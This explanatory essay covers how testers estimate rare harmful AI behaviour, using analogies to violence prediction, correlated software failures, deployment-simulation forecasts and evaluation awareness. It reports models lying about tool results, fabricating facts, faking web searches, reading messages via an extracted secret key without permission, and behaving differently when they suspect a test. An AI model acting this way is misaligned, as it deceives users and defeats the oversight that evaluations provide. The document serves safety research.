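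Other parts of the argument do apply to models. Meyerson discusses a case in which 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner didn't take part. Each prisoner has a 96% chance of being guilty, but few people would convict one on that basis, because none of the evidence is about that prisoner in particular. A model's own episodes do provide evidence about that particular model. But a verdict that relies mainly on a guess about how many models are dangerous has the same weakness as convicting a prisoner on the 96% figure.

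Meyerson also separates how likely the harm must be from how sure the state must be of that likelihood. One proposal for confining mentally ill people would require a 90% chance of violence or self-harm within six months, proved beyond reasonable doubt. A rule for releasing models also needs both standards. A limit of one harmful act in a million episodes means little unless the rule also specifies how confident the tester must be and how reliable the grader must be.

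### Mistakes that confinement hides

A person who remains locked up has little chance to show that release would have been safe. If a released person commits a violent act, it may make the news, while detaining a harmless person looks like a success. Researchers build risk tools by following released offenders, so they have little direct evidence about people whom officials consider too dangerous to release.

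A rare exception followed a 1966 US Supreme Court decision. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for mentally ill prisoners after his sentence expired, and the court ruled that the commitment procedure had denied him equal protection. The state then moved nearly 1,000 patients from two hospitals for the criminally insane to ordinary mental hospitals.

*The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that four years later, about half of the patients were in civil mental hospitals, 27% were living in the community, 14% had died, and only 3% were in prison or a hospital for the criminally insane. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* (1973) reports that 26 of the 967 patients returned to such a hospital between 1966 and 1970.

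These figures suggest that most of the patients had not needed such strict confinement, but they don't show that all of them were harmless. Most were middle-aged after an average of 14 years in institutions, and half were still in hospital. Among 98 patients in a follow-up sample who reached the community, 14 behaved violently. A rule based on being under 50 and having a more serious criminal record would have flagged 36 of the 98, of whom 11 became violent and 25 did not. Researchers could count those 25 false positives only because the patients had left hospital.

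A developer can keep sampling a model after deciding not to release it. If a test flags a model because of a few suspicious episodes, the developer can save the weights, run ten million more episodes and have a better grader reread the old transcripts. If the suspicious episodes turn out to be grading errors, the developer can reverse the decision. No comparable check exists for a detained person. However, these checks only show how the model behaves in tests, and it may behave differently with real users.

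However, researchers can sample the old model again only if the developer keeps its weights after retraining. Outside researchers can't check a decision to withhold a model unless the developer gives them access to it, and a company that has moved on to a newer model has little commercial reason to pay for more tests of the old one.

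## What changes when every copy runs the same weights?

Because every copy of a model runs the same weights, testers can learn about all of them at once, but any fault they miss is also in every copy. A parole board that wrongly releases a prisoner has misjudged one person, while a developer that wrongly releases a model may start a million instances of it on the same day.

### A million observations of one subject

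A million episodes of one model are all observations of the same subject, whereas a study of a million people observes each person once. If no episode contains a failure, the zero-failure bound also applies to an instance that starts next week, because it will have the same weights, as long as its inputs resemble those in the test. A bound from the study of people might not apply to someone who moves to town next week, because that person may differ from everyone in the study.

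Discoveries about one instance likewise apply to the others. If one instance misbehaves on a certain input, every other instance has the same probability of misbehaving on it, and a tester can confirm the flaw by running the input again. In the 1968 example, identifying one future killer does not make the others easier to find.

One repair can also reach every copy, whereas treating one violent patient does not cure the others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more inclined to please users, including by validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Restoring an earlier version removed the fault for everyone using ChatGPT, about 500 million people each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

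However, the fault had reached users through the same channel as the repair, and just as easily. A central repair also works only if one organisation runs all the copies. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the flawed version.

### One failure a day, or a million in a day

Suppose a model completes a million episodes a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a harmful failure. The average is one failure a day, but the failures could follow very different patterns.

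If a million daily episodes each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, a given day has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and more than five would happen on only about one day in 1,700. Suppose instead that failure depends on a trigger that every instance meets at the same time, such as a particular news event. If the trigger has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on any day and makes all million episodes fail, the average is still one failure a day, but almost every day has none.

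Statisticians describe the difference with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For *n* episodes that each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the number of failures is:

*variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]*

Here *r* is the correlation between any two episodes. Each episode adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, plus *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the other *n* − 1 episodes. The expression in square brackets is the same one that reduced the effective sample size when a test reused its prompts. The variance is about 1 if failures are independent (*r* = 0) and about a million if all the episodes fail together (*r* = 1). The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average and rises from 1 to 1,000.

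Most triggers would fall between these cases, causing harm only in some instances, perhaps those with a certain tool. If a rare shared trigger causes all the failures, *r* is roughly the share of instances that fail when it occurs. The table varies that share and keeps the average at one failure a day.

| Share of instances that fail when the trigger occurs | How often it occurs | Failures on that day | Standard deviation of daily failures | Chance of a year without any failure |
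|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared trigger | – | – | 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 1 day in 100 | 100 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 1 day in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 96% |
| 100% | 1 day in a million | 1 million | 1,000 | 99.96% |

A correlation of 0.01 would look negligible in most studies, but here it means 10,000 failures on the same day.

The last column shows how warning time changes. If failures are independent, the developer probably sees a first case within a day or two and can work on a repair while cases arrive one at a time. In the bottom row, the first failure would arrive after about 2,700 years on average, with no smaller incidents before it. A first year without failures is therefore weak evidence against a shared trigger.

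The difference between independent and correlated failures also matters to insurers, who sell many policies so that good and bad luck cancel out. If failures are independent, growing from a million episodes a day to 100 million raises the average number of daily failures from 1 to 100 but the standard deviation only from 1 to 10, so losses become easier to predict relative to their average. With a correlation of 0.01 between episodes, the standard deviation grows from 100 to 10,000. It stays at 100 times the average, so the extra customers don't make losses more predictable.

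Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) adds that one AI failure may hit many lines of insurance at once, which makes it harder for an insurer to offset losses in one line with profits in another.

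A report that Kalinich co-wrote compares the risk to terrorism after September 11, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insured losses of more than $40 billion led insurers to restrict terrorism cover until governments backstopped it. Some in the industry think such warnings are overstated and point out that AIUC, a firm connected with the report, would gain if specialist AI insurance grew.

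Recovery is also harder when everyone needs it at the same time. In the best-known case, which involved ordinary software, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers on July 19, 2024. The update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days later. If the crashes had been spread over several years, each customer's technicians would have had time to deal with their own.

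An AI company that hosts its own model could withdraw a bad version faster than technicians can restart millions of machines. But withdrawal doesn't undo what the instances have already done, and customers who rely on the model would all lose it at the same time.

### When a million episodes count as one

CrowdStrike had tested the software behind the outage, and its first several deployments had gone well. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the fault went unnoticed. A new type of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values. In the tests and first deployments, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the missing value did no harm. An update on July 19 needed that value and exposed the fault. Any number of further tests with the wildcard would have passed.

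If a model's failure depends on a trigger absent from the test inputs, a million clean episodes provide no evidence about what the model does when the trigger occurs. The zero-failure bound covers only the kinds of input that the tester sampled.

Sampling at random from real use doesn't solve the problem if the trigger affects every instance at once. If a trigger is either present or absent for a whole day, a million real tasks run on one ordinary day count as only one trial. One clean trial can rule out, with 95% confidence, only triggers that occur on more than 95% of days. To show that a day-long trigger occurs on fewer than one day in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years, no matter how many instances ran each day.

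A tester can do better by creating unusual conditions, such as different dates, simulated news or new versions of the model's tools. This works only if the tester thinks of the right condition, as CrowdStrike's engineers would have had to think of trying a real value in the 21st field. All deployed instances also share the condition of no longer being in a test, which is especially hard to recreate and which some models can notice.

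### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers have long tried to protect critical systems from shared faults by having several teams write the same program. This approach, called N-version programming, runs the programs side by side and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one in 1,000 inputs, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

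In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and the accepted versions then ran on the same million random inputs.

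Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more and too many to be due to chance. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

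About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from the two universities shared faults. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the computer's rounding makes them differ in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes. They cautioned that they had tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines.

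In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, against about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

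Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The improvement came from removing isolated mistakes. When enough members of a group had the same fault, the vote gave the wrong answer. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419, and the groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures.

Those programs came from a mixture of models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared mixtures with groups of programs from a single model, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Across all groups of three, voting achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. Random sampling makes a model's attempts differ,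 but much less than the attempts of different models do.

Using models from several companies gives only partial protection against shared failures. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated failures than two weak models from the same company. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' results on shared wrong answers.

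The amount of correlation a researcher finds depends partly on how they define independence. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that estimates of excessive agreement between models can nearly vanish when the analyst chooses a different baseline. A baseline that allowed for some inputs being harder than others would probably remove part of the excess in the 1986 experiment as well. This would help explain why the programs agree, but as Knight and Leveson point out, someone who relies on a backup cares only whether the programs fail on the same input.

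Engineers who need extreme reliability also can't settle the matter by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. Checking that two programs fail together only once in ten billion runs takes as many runs as checking one program for the same rate.

### Instances that differ, and instances that affect each other

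Instances with the same weights still differ in their instructions, histories, memories and tools. A customer-service instance that has only a search tool can't commit a harmful act that requires changing a company's files, but an instance that has been editing the company's software for six hours might.

Because of these differences, a real correlation would usually be well below 1. They lower it less than their number might suggest, because many products use the same few arrangements. A fault in just one popular tool could affect every instance that uses it.

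One person's violent act has little bearing on whether the next person will be violent, except when it prompts imitation, as when publicity about an attack inspires another. Instances of a model can also influence one another when one reads what another has written. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a 2026 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that harmful tendencies might spread between instances through such influence. A model may behave well at release and in nearly all situations, yet adopt a harmful goal in a rare situation that arises only in real use. If the goal is ambitious and long-term, the affected instance has a reason to pass it on, because more instances working towards it make success more likely.

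Suppose that one instance in a million develops such a tendency on its own. If each affected instance passed it on to an average of two others, more than a million would have it after 20 rounds. If each passed it on to an average of half an instance, the chain would usually die out quickly, affecting an average of two instances in total. The outcome depends almost entirely on how readily the tendency spreads, and a test made up of separate episodes can't measure this because no episode can affect another. The measured rate would be one in a million in both cases.

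Early episodes would then be a poor guide to later ones, because the instances would change one another's chances over time even though the weights stayed the same. Dawid gives the similar example of a student whose exam results change his confidence.

According to the post, this was quite unlikely with the models of its time, because they were unreliable, bad at acting unnoticed and poor at long-term planning, but the danger will probably grow as models improve. The post's milder example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. That episode shows that an odd trait can become common in a deployed model, but it involved no long-term plan, and people noticed it.

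Even if earlier models ran for months without any such spreading, that record loses much of its value as evidence about the next model, because the skills that would make spreading possible improve from model to model. Redwood Research grants that if past deployments resembled the next one, a developer could reasonably conclude that the next model will probably be fine too. Of the company risk reports Redwood Research reviewed, only Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model discussed the problem, and Redwood Research thought that report's overall assessment still took too little account of it. Redwood Research asks developers to assess whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout its use, instead of assuming that they remain as they were on the first day.

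## Do rates measured before release match the rates after it?

A test shows how a model behaves on inputs and under conditions the tester chose. Real users send other requests, and the product around the model may differ from the test set-up, so the rate of harmful acts can change after release even though the weights stay the same. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*.

The rate in use depends on two things for each kind of input:

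*rate in use = sum over all kinds of input of [share of inputs of this kind × average elicitation probability for this kind]*

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 medical questions and one in a million other questions. If 1% of the test questions are medical, the measured rate will be about 11 harmful answers per million. If 5% of users' questions are medical, the rate after release will be about 51 per million. Testing a billion more questions with the same 1% mix would only make the estimate of 11 per million more precise.

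New users and tasks change the shares in this formula. A developer who learns the new shares can recalculate the rate from the old results, but only for kinds of input that the test included. New tools and surroundings change the elicitation probabilities. For example, a model that reports search results honestly while its search tool works may invent them when the tool fails. The shares and probabilities also change over time, as school terms begin, news breaks and the developer revises the model's standing instructions.

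### Violence tools in unfamiliar groups

Tools for predicting human violence have the same problem. A tool is *calibrated* if its risk estimates match what happens, so that about 40% of the people it rates at 40% become violent. If a hospital where a quarter of the patients become violent used the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, roughly 40% of the patients it flagged would become violent, compared with fewer than one in five at a clinic where a tenth of the patients do. Clinic staff who relied on the hospital's figure would estimate a flagged patient's risk at more than twice its true level.

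This example assumes that the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, which may be too generous. Douglas and colleagues report that researchers have not validated most violence tools outside the sample used to build them, and that few validation studies cover women, ethnic minorities or people motivated by extremism. They also cite a review of newly published prediction models in general, in which other researchers had checked only 16% within five years and accuracy generally fell in those checks.

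To check a violence prediction tool in a new setting, researchers have to follow people for months or years after their release. An AI developer can count a model's misbehaviour within weeks and already has a large record of what users ask.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used such a record to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They picked user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, deleted everything after each message, and had the new model write the next reply. For example, if a user had asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form, the researchers might keep everything through the second question and have GPT-5.4 answer it.

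An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet. Graders, which were also language models, then measured how often each listed kind occurred, and that rate became the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. Its main advantage is that the mix of inputs comes from real use, so nobody has to guess it. Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than hand-written prompts do, which reduces evaluation awareness.

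The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Only three of the releases could be forecast, because each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model. The graders tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and nine concerned the model's conduct, such as claiming to have finished work it had not done.

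The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two errors in the rival forecasts used for comparison, and both corrections made the rivals look better.

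### How close the forecasts came

The 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

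The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
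| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools, which includes inventing what a tool returned, was almost exact even though the rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. That forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of its earlier level, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

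The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies the GPT-5.2 rates.

In a similar comparison, their main test, the researchers expected the simulation to beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time. The outcome depended mainly on three common or badly forecast behaviours. The simulation gained most on lying about tools and lost most on fabricated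 facts and calculator hacking.

The result was poor partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so assuming no change was often nearly right. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and selecting the categories where they did guarantees that the no-change forecast was wrong about them.

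Still, a developer can't learn from a no-change forecast that a behavior is about to get worse. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would get worse, but wrongly predicted that calculator hacking would not. Across all three forecasts, it got the direction right in 84% of the cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation did clearly better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For large changes in harmful content, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremism. No model failed on the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change from one model to the next. In real use, the extremism rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

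### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation does not reproduce the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on older ones from GPT-5.2. Any gap between the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations and the real rate must come from the simulated environment. The difference between the two simulated rates shows the effect of using older conversations.

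The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model on different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Preparing the conversations can also distort the results. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details was causing responses to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts.

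This is encouraging, since a developer can fix its own software but cannot control what users ask. But the comparison covers models from one series, released within about seven months of each other and used in the same product. Changes in users' conversations would probably matter more after a bigger change in the model or product.

The researchers also tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the typical category, rates varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models. OpenAI was updating the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. A model's rate of misbehaviour is therefore an average over a period, and the researchers suggest that using only the most recent conversations might have reduced the errors.

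The study provides less evidence about grading errors, because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the rates measured after release. If the grader for violent wrongdoing wrongly flagged 10 harmless replies in 100,000, about 10 of the 15.9 flags per 100,000 would be false both before and after release, and the forecast would still match the measured rate. The study tests whether a developer can predict the rate at which its graders flag replies, which is the true rate of misbehaviour only if the graders are right.

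The researchers also left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, outside developers who build products on the models, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Forecasts from the remaining conversations may not hold for the excluded users and conversations, much as a violence prediction tool developed on men may not work for women.

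### Forecasting from public conversations

To see how well outside researchers could do without OpenAI's private records, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to two older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations.

The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would be right half the time. That is a modest success, but the WildChat conversations were up to three years old and came from users of much weaker models.

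Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to judge the model's conduct. Without it, the average error for those behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may be a poorer guide to how people use other companies' models. The result also doesn't show that public conversations would work for agents that carry out tasks.

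### How common could an unnoticed misbehaviour be?

The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's replies. After the release, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found none.

Williams and colleagues set the threshold by assuming that the audit would certainly notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing anything above the threshold and allowed for up to ten new kinds, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each. The threshold is then the rate *p* that satisfies:

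*probability of fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 conversations, at rate p = 0.5%*

A behaviour that occurs in about one reply in 35,000 (0.00286%) would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The rule of three would give an upper limit on the rate about seven times lower, but it assumes the tester is looking for one known act and would recognise a single case.

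Little evidence supports the assumption that ten cases are enough for the audit to notice a new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers have one example, calculator hacking, which was fairly common when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. They established only after release that their audit would have found it beforehand. If the audit needed 100 cases, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%. Even with a threshold of 0.00286%, a new kind of misbehaviour just below it could occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies.

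### Acts too rare for the sample

OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing one case. They suggest a form of importance sampling for such failures but did not test it.

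The 20 tracked behaviours are a favourable test of forecasting because even the rarest occurred about twice in 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's real use, often enough for graders to count cases both before and after release. Accurate forecasts of these rates give little reason to trust a forecast for an act a thousand times rarer, which might depend on a trigger absent from the old conversations.

### Abilities that old conversations never call on

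People ask a model for things they think it can do. If a new model can run a company's accounts and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain few requests to do so. Replaying them would give almost no evidence about whether the new model would commit fraud. Neither more samples nor importance sampling would help, because no correction can recover a kind of request that is absent from the sample.

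Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. They add that conversations may also differ after a release because of new applications, new connections to other companies' tools, world events and seasonal changes. A developer can write test tasks for a new ability, but then has to guess how often users will ask for each one, and replaying real conversations was meant to avoid that guesswork.

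The method also simulates only one reply. In real use, a user may respond to a bad answer by pushing for a worse one, and the model's earlier replies affect its later ones. In a replayed conversation, the older model wrote the earlier replies. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

### Long tasks with tools

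Agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, websites or other systems. The files may have changed since the original task, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools, and tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed a judge model one real run and one simulated run and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources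 and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. This checked the simulated tools but did not test a forecast for a new model. A more capable model may also take a different route through a task, and the original record would then contain less information for simulating the tools' responses.

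OpenAI has since used the method before larger releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged run, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission. A judge comparing simulated runs with real ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, so it told them apart slightly better than chance.

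Neither model triggered the highest severity level, which covers acts that form part of a broader harmful plan. With no such cases in 54,218 runs, the rule of three puts the upper limit on Astra's rate at about one in 18,000, assuming the monitor would have caught every case and the runs were independent.

Comparing the two models on the same tasks is safer than treating either figure as a rate for real use. In April, OpenAI reported a rate of 0.01% for similarly severe conduct by both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The September figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than ten times higher, but by then OpenAI had widened its list of misbehaviours from six categories to 11 and changed its sample of tasks. These changes could account for some or all of the difference.

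The tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff, who use Codex to work on the company's software. Outside customers have different systems, habits and ideas about what an agent may do without asking. OpenAI therefore treats the result as additional evidence about the risk of using Astra inside the company, and says it does not directly measure how safely the model will behave for everyone else.

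## What can sampling show if the model can tell it is being tested?

If a judge can tell a simulated task from a real one, the task may also look artificial to the model working on it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its rate of harmful acts in testing will differ from its rate in real use, no matter how many episodes the tester runs.

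Psychiatrists and parole boards have long had this problem. A patient who wants to leave hospital has good reason to stay calm while talking to the doctor who decides on discharge. The doctor could interview the patient ten more times and learn more about how the patient behaves in interviews, but little about how the patient behaves after an argument at home.

### Why a bigger test doesn't help

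A tester can often correct for ordinary distribution shift. If medical questions turn out to be more common in use than in the test, the tester can give the medical results more weight. With evaluation awareness, the results that need more weight come from episodes the model takes for real use, and the test may contain hardly any. The overall rate is:

*rate of harmful acts = (share of episodes the model takes for tests × rate in those) + (share it takes for real use × rate in those)*

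Suppose a model never does harm when it suspects a test, and commits a harmful act in one in 10,000 of the episodes it believes are real. If it recognises 99% of test episodes, its rate of harmful acts in testing will be one in a million. If it wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real episodes, its rate in real use will be 95 in a million. A billion test episodes would contain about 1,000 harmful acts, enough to estimate the test rate to within about 6%, but the rate in real use would still be about 95 times higher.

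A clean test is also weaker evidence about such a model, because only the episodes it believes are real count towards the rule of three. The table shows what a million clean test episodes would establish.

| Share of test episodes the model recognises | Episodes that count | Upper limit on the rate in episodes the model takes for real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| 5% | 950,000 | 3.2 in a million |
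| 90% | 100,000 | 30 in a million |
| 99% | 10,000 | 300 in a million |
| 99.99% | 100 | 3% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

For this model, reducing the share of episodes it recognises as tests from 99.99% to 99% would help as much as running a hundred times as many episodes. The table describes a worst case, however, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently.

### How often do models recognise tests?

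Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate instance of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also had a monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

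| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test by the detector | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (public mathematics test) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |
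| OpenAI's private question-answering test | 98.89% | 0% | 0.8% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or requests to create a file with a typical test name. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with school assignments. Simulated use, which replays real conversations with a new model, was about as hard to recognise as real use. These results support using simulation to make tests look real, at least for chat.

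The detector's ability to recognise tests doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves differently in them. The detector was given a whole transcript and asked directly whether it came from a test, while a model at work may never consider the question. In the tests for scheming, the detector recognised nearly every transcript, but the model's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of them. Even a model that mentions a test may behave as it would have otherwise. Williams and colleagues did find that graders more often judged reasoning about being tested to have affected the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated use, but a grader's reading of a transcript is weaker evidence than a comparison of behaviour with and without the suspicion.

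The detector's accuracy is close to that of the 1968 test for future killers, so it has the same trouble with rare cases. If 100 of a model's 100,000 conversations were tests, fewer than 2% of the conversations the detector called tests would be tests, but only about one of the roughly 94,500 it called real would be a test. When tests are this rare, a model could trust a judgment that a conversation is real far more than a judgment that it is a test. That is a problem for testers if the model would misbehave only when confident that nobody is testing it.

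Figures for newer models are higher, though nobody has measured them all in the same way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure doesn't show how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If it had the thought equally often there, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

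In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts had internal readings that connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure comes from the model's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. The share scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

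Reading internal activity matters because models don't always say when they suspect a test. Anthropic had already reported this of the earlier Mythos 5. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicion significantly more than prior models.

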